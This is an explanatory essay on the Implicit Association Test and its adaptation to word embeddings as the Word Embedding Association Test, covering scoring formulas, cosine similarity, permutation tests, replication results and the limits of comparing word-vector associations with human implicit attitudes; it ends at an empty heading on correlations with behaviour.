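# The Implicit Association Test as the model for the Word Embedding Association Test, and the limits of the analogy

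## The Implicit Association Test and word embeddings

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) is a timed task from social psychology in which people sort words or pictures into categories by pressing one of two keys. Psychologists use differences in sorting speed to infer how strongly people associate one category with another, for example flowers with pleasantness. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the test. *The Implicit Association Test* (Ratliff and Smith, 2024) reports that by late 2023 visitors to the website of Project Implicit, a nonprofit that runs public versions of the test, had completed more than forty million IATs.

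A word embedding, a tool from the computer processing of language, is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called a vector. A program computes these vectors from the contexts in which the words appear in a large body of text. In 2017 the computer scientists Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted the IAT to word embeddings, creating the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They kept the IAT's design but measured how close the words' vectors were to one another instead of timing a person's responses. Researchers have since used the WEAT to look for social bias in language technology. Whether a WEAT score is evidence of such bias depends on how much of the reasoning behind the IAT also applies to vectors.

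### Attitudes and stereotypes

In this literature, an attitude is an evaluation, such as liking or disliking insects or a group of people. A stereotype is a belief about the characteristic traits of a group, such as the belief that scientists are men. An attitude or stereotype is explicit when the person reports it. After the first IAT experiment, for instance, the students marked on a drawing of a thermometer, numbered from 0 to 99, how warmly they felt towards flowers and towards insects.

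Psychologists use "implicit" in two ways. Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji (1995) used it to describe something in the mind. They defined an implicit attitude as a trace of past experience that affects how someone feels or acts towards a social object, but that the person fails to recognise by introspection or mistakes for something else. In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) recommend a more modest usage, in which "implicit" describes the measurement and means "indirect". An implicit attitude is then one that a researcher infers from performance on some task, whether or not the person is aware of having it.

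### A session of the test

The original flower–insect test had five steps. The standard version now has seven blocks of trials, because it splits each of the two combined tasks into a shorter and a longer block. The trial counts below are typical values from Greenwald and colleagues' 2021 guidelines.

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | flowers | insects |
| 2 | 20 | pleasant | unpleasant |
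| 3 | 20 | flowers, pleasant | insects, unpleasant |
| 4 | 40 | flowers, pleasant | insects, unpleasant |
| 5 | 30 | insects | flowers |
| 6 | 20 | insects, pleasant | flowers, unpleasant |
| 7 | 40 | insects, pleasant | flowers, unpleasant |

In the first block, the participant sees one word at a time in the middle of a screen and presses the left key for *tulip* or *daisy* and the right key for *wasp* or *maggot*. The category names stay on the screen as a reminder. The second block works the same way with pleasant words (*peace*, *rainbow*) and unpleasant ones (*filth*, *poison*). Both blocks are easy and serve as practice.

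Blocks 3 and 4 combine the two tasks. Flower and insect names alternate with pleasant and unpleasant words, but there are still only two keys, so the left key means "flower or pleasant" and the right key means "insect or unpleasant". A run of trials might go *tulip* (left), *filth* (right), *wasp* (right), *peace* (left). In block 5 the evaluative words disappear and the participant learns to sort flowers and insects with the keys swapped. In blocks 6 and 7 the evaluative words return on their old keys, so insects now share a key with pleasant words and flowers share one with unpleasant words.

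On every trial the computer records the latency, the time from the word's appearance to the correct keypress. If the participant presses the wrong key, the usual software keeps timing until they press the right one, so mistakes lengthen the latency. Half of the participants normally do the insects-and-pleasant pairing first, because practice with one pairing can interfere with the next. Block 5 has extra trials for the same reason.

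Psychologists call flowers and insects the target categories, and pleasant and unpleasant the attribute categories. Other IATs use the same procedure with different categories. A test of racial attitudes replaces flowers and insects with names or faces from two racial groups. A test of a stereotype also replaces pleasant and unpleasant. For example, one of the early web versions paired *male* and *female* with *career* and *family*.

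### Why speed stands for association

Greenwald and colleagues opened their 1998 paper with a thought experiment. You are asked to say "hello" to male faces and "goodbye" to female faces, and also "hello" to male names and "goodbye" to female names. Mixing the two tasks is easy. If the responses to names are then reversed, so that you say "hello" to female names and "goodbye" to male names, each task is still easy alone, but mixing them is hard, and you have to slow down to avoid mistakes. They explain this by saying that male names and male faces are already linked in your mind, so it is hard to give them opposite responses.

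The IAT reverses the argument of the thought experiment. The psychologist observes the slowing and infers the link, rather than predicting the slowing from a link everyone knows exists. If someone responds faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, the psychologist infers that this person associates flowers with pleasantness more strongly than insects. The psychologist makes this inference without asking participants whether they like flowers.

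The inference assumes that only association makes one pairing slower than the other, and psychologists dispute how well that assumption holds. The test also gives only a relative measure. Flowers-with-pleasant and insects-with-unpleasant always occur in the same block, so a fast block might reflect a fondness for flowers, a dislike of insects or some of each, all of which can produce the same total score. A score of zero is usually read as no preference between the two, which is compatible with liking both or disliking both.

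### Two ways of scoring

In 1998 Greenwald and colleagues computed the score from the two combined pairings, leaving out the practice blocks and the first two trials of each remaining block. They changed any latency below 300 milliseconds to 300 and any above 3,000 to 3,000. Very fast responses usually come from people pressing before they have read the word, and very slow ones from lapses of attention. Then they took the natural logarithm of each latency, which shortens the long tail of slow responses, averaged the logarithms for each pairing, and subtracted one average from the other.

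This gives one number per person. To describe a whole group, they used Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size in units of standard deviation (a measure of spread). For the flower–insect test, they divided the average of the individual scores by the standard deviation of those scores across people. The 32 students had a mean log difference of 0.234 with a standard deviation of 0.173, so *d* was 0.234 / 0.173, or 1.35. By convention, 0.8 or more is large. This *d* measures the effect in the group, not in any single student, and it is larger when participants' scores are more alike, even if the average difference is the same. Elsewhere in the same paper, they divided by the pooled standard deviation of the two pairings instead, so *d* does not always have the same denominator.

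Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, proposed the D score, the scoring rule that most researchers now use. It drops the logarithm and divides each person's difference by the spread of that person's latencies. The reasoning is that people who respond slowly also tend to respond more variably and to show bigger gaps in milliseconds between any two conditions, for reasons unrelated to the associations being tested.

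In its current form the rule discards trials longer than 10 seconds, and it excludes anyone who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds. It uses blocks 3 and 6 as well as 4 and 7. If M stands for the mean latency in a block, and the participant met flowers-with-pleasant first, then

D = ½ × [ (M₆ − M₃) / SD₃,₆ + (M₇ − M₄) / SD₄,₇ ]

where SD₃,₆ is the standard deviation of all the latencies in blocks 3 and 6 thrown together, regardless of which pairing they came from. Some software ends a trial at the first keypress, right or wrong. In that case the researcher replaces the latency of each error with the block's average for correct responses plus a penalty, for instance 600 milliseconds.

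An invented example shows how the two rules differ. Two people each complete only one pair of blocks, with four trials in each pairing and latencies measured in milliseconds.

| | Flowers with pleasant | Insects with pleasant | Gap in means | Gap in mean logs | SD of all eight | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady person | 500, 600, 700, 800 | 600, 700, 900, 1,000 | 150 | 0.20 | 167 | 0.90 |
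| Erratic person | 350, 450, 850, 950 | 450, 550, 1,050, 1,150 | 150 | 0.21 | 311 | 0.48 |

Both people are 150 milliseconds slower when insects share the key with pleasant words, and the 1998 rule gives them nearly the same score. The erratic person's D score is only about half as large as the other's, because a gap of 150 milliseconds is less remarkable when latencies vary so much. The gap between the pairings also adds to the overall spread in the denominator, so D cannot grow without limit. With equal numbers of trials in each pairing, it always lies between −2 and 2.

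### Reliability and construct validity

A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when it is repeated or its items are replaced with equivalent ones. For the IAT, researchers distinguish test–retest reliability, the correlation between two sessions with the same people, from internal consistency, the agreement between parts of one session. In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, the simplest check of internal consistency is to correlate the score from blocks 3 and 6 with the score from blocks 4 and 7.

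Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is said to measure. A good ruler gives repeatable readings of a person's height, but those readings are a poor measure of the person's weight. A self-esteem questionnaire looks like a measure of self-esteem, but sorting flower names looks much less like a measure of an attitude, so the case for the IAT has to rest on other evidence, as Ratliff and Smith explain. Its scores should agree with other measures of the same attitude, be independent of measures of unrelated things, and differ between groups of people whose attitudes ought to differ.

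The choice of the D score shows why such evidence needs interpretation. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji favoured scoring rules whose results correlated more highly with self-reports. They argued by analogy that, because weight depends partly on height, a more precise ruler should raise the correlation between the two. But they also noted that adding word problems to a mathematics test may raise its correlation with verbal ability while making it a worse test of mathematics. A higher correlation indicates a better measure only if what the two measures share is the thing of interest, and the correlation alone cannot establish that. They judged that their own case resembled height and weight. Anyone who validates a WEAT score by correlating it with something else has to make the same kind of judgement.

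### How a word gets its vector

The training program uses only text, with no separate information about what the words mean. It works because words with related meanings tend to appear in similar contexts.

Word2vec, one of the two best-known methods, turns this into a prediction task. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) presented two versions of it and reported learning good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. In an example from *Word Embeddings and Their Use In Sentence Classification Tasks* (2016), the first version, continuous bag-of-words, predicts *mat* from the context *the cat sits on the*. The second, skip-gram, predicts the context words from *mat*.

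Skip-gram works as follows. Every word starts with two vectors of random numbers, one for its role as the current word and one for its role as a context word. The first of these becomes the embedding. To estimate how likely a context word c is to appear near a word w, the program takes the dot product of w's vector and c's context vector: it multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. It then converts the dot products for the whole vocabulary into probabilities:

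p(c | w) = exp(v′c · vw) / Σk exp(v′k · vw)

Here vw is the vector of w, v′c is the context vector of c, and the sum runs over every word k in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors to make the words that occur nearby more probable. That sum is slow to compute, so a common shortcut called negative sampling draws a few random words for each real pair and trains the vectors to distinguish the real neighbour from the random words.

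Suppose the text contains *rose* near *garden*. The program nudges the vector of *rose* a little towards the context vector of *garden* and a little away from those of the randomly drawn words. When *tulip* later appears near *garden*, the program does the same to the vector of *tulip*. Over millions of sentences, the two vectors receive many of the same nudges, including from *petals*, *vase* and *bloom*, and end up in the same region. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) describes this as the convergence of the vectors of words with similar contexts.

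GloVe, which a group at Stanford University released in 2014, reaches a similar result by first counting how often each word occurs within a few words of each other word across the whole text. It then looks for vectors whose dot products, after an adjustment for each word, come as close as possible to the logarithms of those counts. If *rose* and *tulip* occur near the same words about equally often, similar vectors will fit the counts for both.

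With either method, two words can get similar vectors without occurring side by side. Synonyms are the clearest case, as Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) point out in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*. Writers seldom use two synonyms together, but both relate to every other word in much the same way. So *rose* and *love* can have similar vectors because they appear with many of the same other words, even if people don't often write about loving roses.

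### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product again. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers.

Real embeddings usually have a few hundred numbers per word, but two are enough to show how cosine similarity is calculated. Let *rose* be (3, 1), *wasp* (1, 3) and *peace* (4, 2). The dot product of *rose* and *peace* is 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 14. Their lengths are √10 and √20, which multiply to about 14.14, so the cosine is 14 / 14.14, or 0.99. For *wasp* and *peace* the dot product is 1 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 10, the lengths again multiply to 14.14, and the cosine is 0.71. *Rose* is therefore closer to *peace* than *wasp* is, by 0.28. The WEAT builds its score from differences of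 this kind, averaged over lists of words. Doubling *rose* to (6, 2) would not change these results, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

The cosine runs from −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions, through 0, for vectors at right angles, to 1, for vectors that point the same way. Durrheim and colleagues describe these values as opposite meaning, no relation and identical meaning. This is useful shorthand but oversimplifies the lower end, because words with opposite meanings often appear in the same kinds of sentence. Durrheim and colleagues also note that male and female words lie close together, since both refer to human beings. A high cosine between *man* and *woman* therefore reflects how similarly people use the two words. To find out what separates them, a researcher has to compare each with a third word, such as *career*.

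Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, in which a word has one vector (a list of numbers) wherever it occurs. The flower *rose* and the verb in "prices rose" therefore have the same vector. Later language models produce contextual embeddings, in which a word gets a new vector in each sentence.

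## How reaction times were replaced by vector similarity

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the Word Embedding Association Test in the April 2017 *Science* paper *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They took the word lists of existing IATs and looked up each word's vector in an embedding.

"Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases" used an embedding that GloVe's developers had already computed from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages containing about 840 billion words. The embedding has 2.2 million entries of 300 numbers each, with capitalised and lower-case forms counted separately. Using a ready-made embedding left the researchers fewer choices that could skew the result and made the work easier to repeat. It also brought the tests closer to real applications, since developers were using embeddings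 of this kind in their products.

Caliskan and colleagues use "bias" in a broad sense common in machine learning, where it means any prior information that a system brings to a task. In this sense, associating flowers with pleasantness is a bias, though a harmless one. They call a bias "stereotyped" if it comes from aspects of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and they call actions based on such a bias "prejudiced". A WEAT score by itself can only show bias in the broad sense. Whether the bias is also stereotyped depends on what the words refer to and what is known about the harm.

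### Why similarity can stand in for speed

Replacing response speed with cosine similarity requires the assumption that people quickly pair words whose vectors are similar. Caliskan and colleagues (2016) made this assumption in an early draft of the paper and supported it with research on semantic priming. Caliskan and Lewis later repeated it, with the same support, in *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*.

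In semantic priming, a person responds faster to a word because a related word came just before it. In a typical experiment, people hear *dog* and then *cat*, and decide as fast as they can whether the second item is a real word. They usually answer faster than they would after an unrelated word. In 1995 the psychologist Helen Moss and colleagues measured this effect for several kinds of word pair.

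McDonald and Lowe (1998), in *Modelling Functional Priming and the Associative Boost*, tried to reproduce those results from text alone. In about ten million words of written British English, they counted how often each of 446 context words occurred within three words of each test word. They weighted the counts by how distinctive each combination was, which gave them a vector for each test word, and compared the vectors by cosine. The average cosine was 0.28 for related pairs and 0.13 for unrelated pairs.

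The table lists the cosine similarity of each type of word pair alongside human response times. Same-category pairs are words like *dog* and *cat*, and functionally related pairs are words like *knife* and *bread*. Pairs are "associated" if people tend to name one word when asked for the first thing the other brings to mind.

| Type of pair | Cosine of related pairs minus unrelated pairs | Priming in people (milliseconds) |
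|---|---|---|
| Same category, associated | 0.27 | 94 |
| Same category, not associated | 0.18 | 36 |
| Functional relation, associated | 0.11 | 71 |
| Functional relation, not associated | 0.05 | 41 |

In every row, the related words had more similar vectors and people responded to them faster. Within each type of relation, association also increased both the cosine gap and the priming. But across types, a larger gap did not always come with more priming. Unassociated words from the same category had a larger gap than associated words with a functional relation, but only about half as much priming.

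McDonald and Lowe explain the mismatch by how words fit into sentences. *Bread* and *fruit* can both follow *eat* or *serve*, so they share many contexts. *Knife* and *bread* belong to the same scene but have different roles in it, so they share fewer. The cosine between such vectors mostly reflects how easily one word could replace the other, but people also respond quickly to words linked in other ways.

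This evidence reasonably supports the claim that similar vectors go with faster responses on average, but it does not provide a rule for converting cosines into milliseconds. Applying it to the IAT also requires a further step from priming, because the delay in an IAT comes from two categories sharing a key, not from one word preceding another. Caliskan and colleagues do not claim to have such a rule. They write in their supplement that similarities between vectors have no intuitive interpretation, and that their results do not depend on giving them one. They need only the weaker assumption that a higher cosine indicates a stronger association.

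### The association score and the effect size

In the WEAT's notation, X and Y are the two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, and A and B are the two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. X and Y must be the same size. In the first test, each of the four sets has 25 words.

The calculation starts with one target word, w. Its association score is its average cosine similarity to the words in A, minus its average cosine similarity to the words in B:

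s(w, A, B) = mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b)

A positive score means the word is closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. Averaging over lists matters because most words have several meanings. The insect list, for example, includes *cricket* and *fly*, whose vectors also reflect the sport and the verb. Caliskan and colleagues use what they call small baskets of terms so that no single pair of words determines the result.

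Here is an invented example with two words in each set. The middle columns contain the cosines.

| Target word | *peace* | *love* | *filth* | *poison* | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *tulip* | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10 |
| *daisy* | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.24 − 0.18 = 0.06 |
| *wasp* | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 − 0.15 = −0.02 |
| *maggot* | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.09 − 0.15 = −0.06 |

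The test statistic adds up the scores of the words in X and subtracts the scores of the words in Y:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum over x in X of s(x, A, B) − sum over y in Y of s(y, A, B)

For the four words above, this is 0.16 − (−0.08) = 0.24. The sum gets larger as the lists get longer, so Caliskan and colleagues also compute an effect size. It uses means instead of sums and divides by the standard deviation of the association scores of all the target words together:

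d = [mean over x in X of s(x, A, B) − mean over y in Y of s(y, A, B)] / SD over all w in X and Y of s(w, A, B)

The flowers have a mean score of 0.08 and the insects −0.04, a difference of 0.12. The mean of all four scores is 0.02, and their squared distances from it add up to 0.016. Dividing that by four and taking the square root gives the population standard deviation, 0.063, and so d = 0.12 / 0.063 = 1.90. Dividing by three instead gives the sample standard deviation, 0.073, and d = 1.64. The formula in the paper does not specify which to use. The supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original code used the sample version. The choice changes d considerably with four words but hardly at all with fifty.

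When rearranged, the numerator closely parallels the IAT. It equals the average cosine for flowers with pleasant words plus the average for insects with unpleasant words, minus the averages for the two opposite combinations. In the example, that is (0.26 + 0.15) − (0.18 + 0.11) = 0.12. The pairings in the first bracket share keys in blocks 3 and 4 of the IAT, and those in the second share keys in blocks 6 and 7.

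The WEAT is therefore a relative measure, like the IAT. A positive d means that flowers lean more towards the pleasant words than insects do, but insects can still be closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones.

The denominator of the WEAT effect size, d, is more like the D score's than like that of the IAT's group statistic, because it pools all the scores regardless of which set they came from. As with the D score, the gap between the two sets adds to the spread, so d cannot exceed 2.

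### The permutation test

Two short lists of words will almost always differ a little in their average scores. To judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, Caliskan and colleagues use a permutation test. It pools the target words, divides them into two new sets of equal size, and computes the statistic again. The p-value is the share of all such regroupings whose statistic is larger than the original one:

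p = Pr[S(Xi, Yi, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B)]

Here Xi and Yi are the two sets in one regrouping. The attribute words stay where they are. (The paper's prose describes shuffling the attribute words, but both its formula and its code regroup the target words.)

Four target words can form two ordered pairs in six ways, including the original one.

| First set | Second set | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| *tulip*, *daisy* | *wasp*, *maggot* | 0.24 |
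| *tulip*, *wasp* | *daisy*, *maggot* | 0.08 |
| *tulip*, *maggot* | *daisy*, *wasp* | 0.00 |
| *daisy*, *wasp* | *tulip*, *maggot* | 0.00 |
| *daisy*, *maggot* | *tulip*, *wasp* | −0.08 |
| *wasp*, *maggot* | *tulip*, *daisy* | −0.24 |

No regrouping has a statistic above 0.24, so the formula gives p = 0. This isn't strong evidence, because there are only six possible groupings, including the original. If ties count, p is 1/6, or about 0.17. That is the lowest p possible with two words in each set, so no result could reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

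Two sets of eight words can be regrouped in 12,870 ways, and two sets of 25 in more than a hundred trillion, which is too many to check individually. May and colleagues report that the original code drew 100,000 regroupings at random, fitted a normal curve to their statistics, and read the p-value from the curve's tail. The original paper could therefore report p-values such as 10⁻⁸, which are too small to establish by counting among 100,000 draws. In the four-word example, fitting a normal curve would give a third p-value, 0.05.

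May and colleagues found that the test statistics in their own data did not always follow a normal distribution, so they calculated p by counting the regroupings that gave a statistic at least as large as the observed one. They checked every regrouping if there were 100,000 or fewer. Otherwise, they drew 99,999 at random and added one that counted against the finding, so p could not fall below 0.00001.

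When the p-value is calculated from a normal curve, it depends only on the effect size and the length of the word lists. If each target set has n words, the original statistic lies d × √(n/2) standard deviations above the average regrouping, where d uses the sample standard deviation. For flowers and insects, d = 1.50 and n = 25 give 5.3 standard deviations, which corresponds to the reported p-value of less than 10⁻⁷. The career and family test has a larger effect size, 1.81, but only eight names in each set, and its reported p-value is 10⁻³. A very small p-value may therefore reflect long word lists as much as a strong association.

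### The ten tests

Caliskan and colleagues chose IATs that used words instead of pictures and concerned attitudes in society at large rather than in one subgroup. They ran ten tests with the GloVe embedding, eight of which correspond to a published IAT. They then repeated all ten with a word2vec embedding pretrained on about 100 billion words of Google News.

A positive WEAT effect means that the first target set is more closely associated with the first attribute set, which matches the stereotype or attitude being tested.

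| Target words | Attribute words | Words per target set (GloVe) | People in the IAT | IAT d | WEAT d, GloVe | WEAT d, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
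| The same groups, names from a hiring study | Pleasant, unpleasant | 16 | none | none | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| The same names from the hiring study | Pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | 16 | none | none | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 8 | 38,797 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 28,108 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
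| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 6 | 135 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 42,641 | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

With GloVe, all ten effects are in the expected direction and exceed 0.8, the conventional threshold for a large effect. This is the paper's main result, and it is striking because nobody had designed GloVe or Common Crawl with these associations in mind. The effect sizes match the human results less closely than the directions do. For example, the career and family test has the smallest effect in people and the largest in the embedding.

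The two rows without human figures use names from a field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to 1,300 job advertisements, changing only the applicants' names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be invited to an interview than those with African American names. Bertrand and Mullainathan later argued that implicit bias helps to explain the gap, and Caliskan and colleagues present the WEAT results as further evidence for that explanation. This support is indirect, because the results show that the two groups of names have different associations in web text but contain no information about the employers who read the résumés.

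The human column combines effect sizes from different samples and calculations. The figure of 1.17 for racial attitudes matches the average of two results in the original 1998 study, where Greenwald and colleagues found effects of 1.30 for male names and 1.03 for female names. The three figures based on tens of thousands of people come from self-selected website visitors, whose results Nosek, Banaji and Greenwald reported in *Harvesting Implicit Group Attitudes and Beliefs From a Demonstration Web Site* (2002). They calculated their effect sizes from latencies in milliseconds, while the 1998 figures in the table use logarithms. For flowers and insects, the 1998 data give an effect size of 1.35 with logarithms and 1.19 without.

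The mathematics and arts row has a more serious problem because its two numbers describe different associations. Nosek and colleagues list the row's IAT figure of 0.82 as the result of a test of attitudes towards mathematics and the arts, meaning how much people like one compared with the other. The WEAT in the same row measures whether mathematics is closer than the arts to male words, so it does not replicate that IAT. The website did have a test of gender and science, with an effect of 0.72, but it contrasted science with the liberal arts and used different word lists.

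Will Lowe, who helped to design the paper's significance tests and co-wrote the 1998 priming study, recalculated the GloVe results in *Replication Replication* and obtained the same ten effect sizes. His output includes the test statistics before standardisation. Dividing these by the number of words in each target set gives the gap between the two sets' mean association scores. The gap is 0.090 for flowers and insects and 0.045 for the first test with names from the hiring study, although both have an effect size of 1.50. For mathematics and the arts it is only 0.025, yet the effect size is 1.06. A large effect size can therefore come from a small difference in cosine if the target words' scores vary little.

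### The word2vec rerun

With word2vec, most of the results were similar. The effects were slightly larger than before in the two tests of flowers and musical instruments and in the career and family test. The exceptions all involved lists of names. The effect size in the first test of racial associations fell from 1.41 to 0.58, and in the test with the hiring study's names and the shorter attribute lists it fell from 1.28 to 0.72. In the test of young and old people's names it fell from 1.21 to −0.08, with a p-value of 0.57, so the association had disappeared.

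Caliskan and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the size of the Google News collection. Uncommon words, especially names, occur less often in it, which makes their vectors less precise. The age test also has only eight names in each set. This explanation is plausible, but the rerun cannot confirm it because it changed both the text and the training method. News articles may also portray people with these names differently from the rest of the web.

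The paper reports significant and large effects in every word2vec test except the one on age. But by the convention the paper cites, the effect sizes of 0.58 and 0.72 are medium. The rerun gives good evidence that the flower, instrument and gender results do not depend on one embedding. It gives weaker evidence of this for the racial associations and none for the age association, even though that was one of the strongest on the IAT website.

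### Comparing word vectors with facts

Caliskan and colleagues also introduced the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). The WEAT compares two groups of target words and gives one number for the whole comparison. The WEFAT has a single group of target words and gives each word its own score, which the researcher can compare with a fact about the world, such as the percentage of women in an occupation.

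The score is again the difference between a word's average similarity to A and its average similarity to B. This time, the denominator is the standard deviation of that word's cosines with all the attribute words:

s(w, A, B) = [mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b)] / SD over all x in A and B of cos(w, x)

In the invented example, *tulip* had cosines of 0.30, 0.26, 0.20 and 0.16. Their sample standard deviation is 0.062, so the WEFAT score of *tulip* would be 0.10 / 0.062, or 1.61.

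For the main WEFAT study, A was a list of eight female words, such as *woman* and *she*, and B was a list of eight male words. The target words were 50 occupations, such as *nurse*, *plumber*, *librarian* and *programmer*. The United States Bureau of Labor Statistics had published the share of women in each occupation for 2015. Many official job titles have more than one word, but the embedding has vectors only for single words, so Caliskan and colleagues shortened titles where they could, for example from *chemical engineer* to *engineer*, and left out those they couldn't shorten.

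Occupations with a larger share of women had GloVe vectors closer to the female words, and the correlation between that share and the GloVe scores was 0.90. The GloVe and word2vec scores were also similar, with a correlation of 0.88.

A second study used 50 first names that Americans give to both boys and girls, such as *Kelly*, *Jesse* and *Taylor*. Some names, like *Will*, are also ordinary words, so the researchers removed the fifth of the names whose vectors were furthest from the average of all the name vectors. The correlation with the percentage of women among people with each name was 0.84. Caliskan and colleagues suggest that this was lower than the correlation for occupations because the census figures dated from 1990. In *Replication Replication*, Lowe could not work out how they had derived the percentages from the census file, and used Social Security records instead, which gave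 a correlation of 0.86.

These results show that differences in cosine similarity can reflect facts about the world, which makes the WEAT harder to interpret. If *nurse* is close to female words, the reason may be a stereotype about who ought to be a nurse, the fact that most nurses are women, or both. Caliskan and colleagues acknowledge this by calling some associations "veridical", meaning that they match reality.

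The 2016 draft describes two uses of the same embedding. A program that rates job applicants should not use the link between gender and occupation, but a historian who wants to infer from old job advertisements whether more men or women did a certain job needs that link. The score is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the association is harmful.

### Words in the place of people

Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing their effect sizes directly with those of the IAT, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words, not people. The human effect size of 1.35 for flowers and insects depends on how much 32 students varied, while the WEAT effect size of 1.50 depends on how much 50 flower and insect names varied. The larger WEAT figure therefore does not mean that the preference for flowers is stronger in the embedding than it was in the students.

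The p-values differ in the same way. A small p-value in an IAT study suggests that the result is not due to chance in which people took part. In a WEAT, it means that few other ways of dividing the same words into two groups would produce as large a difference in association. It does not show whether a different group of writers would have produced the same association.

Caliskan and colleagues compare their method to measuring the average strength of an association among everyone who contributed to the text, with no way to see how individuals vary. The average isn't representative either, because no one selected the writers to match any population. It can also conceal large differences between groups. In Nosek and colleagues' test of racial attitudes with photographs of faces, the preference for White over Black faces had an effect size of 0.83 among White visitors and 0.16 among Black visitors.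 An embedding trained on text by both groups would have one vector for each word, so a WEAT would return a single score for both groups combined.

The WEAT has no counterpart to test–retest reliability, because it always gives the same effect size for the same embedding and words. To learn how stable the result is, a researcher has to change something, such as the words, the training text or the training run.

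Caliskan and colleagues describe the WEAT as only "loosely analogous" to an IAT with results averaged over a population. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the bolder argument that their findings add to the IAT's credibility by reproducing its results in such a different setting. The agreement in direction does make it less likely that the IAT results are merely artifacts of pressing keys and timing responses. It does not establish that the IAT measures an individual's attitudes, because the WEAT does not test individuals.

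Later descriptions of the method have not always distinguished it as clearly from the IAT. Caliskan and Lewis describe the WEAT as an estimate of bias that researchers can compare with the IAT's effect size for a group, and they call its effect size analogous to Cohen's *d*. They then repeat the warning that the two effect sizes have different interpretations because the WEAT tests words rather than people.

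## What psychologists have found about the Implicit Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan judged the WEAT partly by whether it reproduced the results of IATs. What a match shows about the WEAT depends on what an IAT score measures. Psychologists broadly agree that averages for large groups are stable, that one person's score is imprecise, and that scores have small positive correlations with behaviour. They disagree about whether those correlations matter, and about how much a score reflects the person, the culture or the task.

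### Reliability

Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, pooled published reliability figures for the IAT and similar tests. The IAT's internal consistency averaged 0.80 across 257 results, and its test–retest reliability averaged 0.50 across 58. A perfect measure would score 1 on both. Scores from different parts of a single session agree well, but people's scores relative to one another shift a good deal between sessions. Evaluative priming, an older method in which a face or word precedes each item to be judged, was less reliable, averaging 0.53 for internal consistency and 0.26 for test–retest reliability.

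Greenwald and Lai consider the IAT reliable enough for studies that correlate scores across many people, but not for diagnosing individuals. The standard error of measurement, which is the typical size of the error in one person's score, shows why:

standard error = SD × √(1 − r)

Here SD is the standard deviation of scores across people and r is the test–retest reliability. If D scores have a standard deviation of 0.45 and a reliability of 0.50, the standard error is 0.32, and a 95% confidence interval extends 0.62 in each direction. For a person with a D score of 0.35, the interval runs from −0.27 to 0.97, or from a mild preference for one group to a very strong preference for the other.

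Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, estimated the uncertainty in each person's score. They took data from 6,902 people who had completed an IAT on the Project Implicit website and recalculated each score 2,000 times from random resamples of that person's trials. On the race test, a D score of 0.35 had an interval from 0.02 to 0.68. Project Implicit used to tell visitors that this score meant a "moderate" preference, though it has since changed its feedback. The interval is narrower than the one above because resampling a single session misses any change between sessions. Even so, the IAT did best of the six tests they compared.

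Most of this noise cancels out in averages. *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, a review that defends the test, covers 3.3 million Americans who took the race IAT online between 2007 and 2020. Their scores showed an implicit preference for White over Black Americans in 65% of cases, but only 29% of respondents said they had such a preference. The respondents were self-selected, and the 65% figure depends on the assumption that a D score of zero means equally strong associations. Greenwald and Lai call it a leap to infer equal associations from equal response times, although they cite a meta-analysis of 36 studies that indirectly supports the assumption. Treating a WEAT effect size of zero as the absence of bias requires a similar assumption about cosines.

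### Correlations with behaviour

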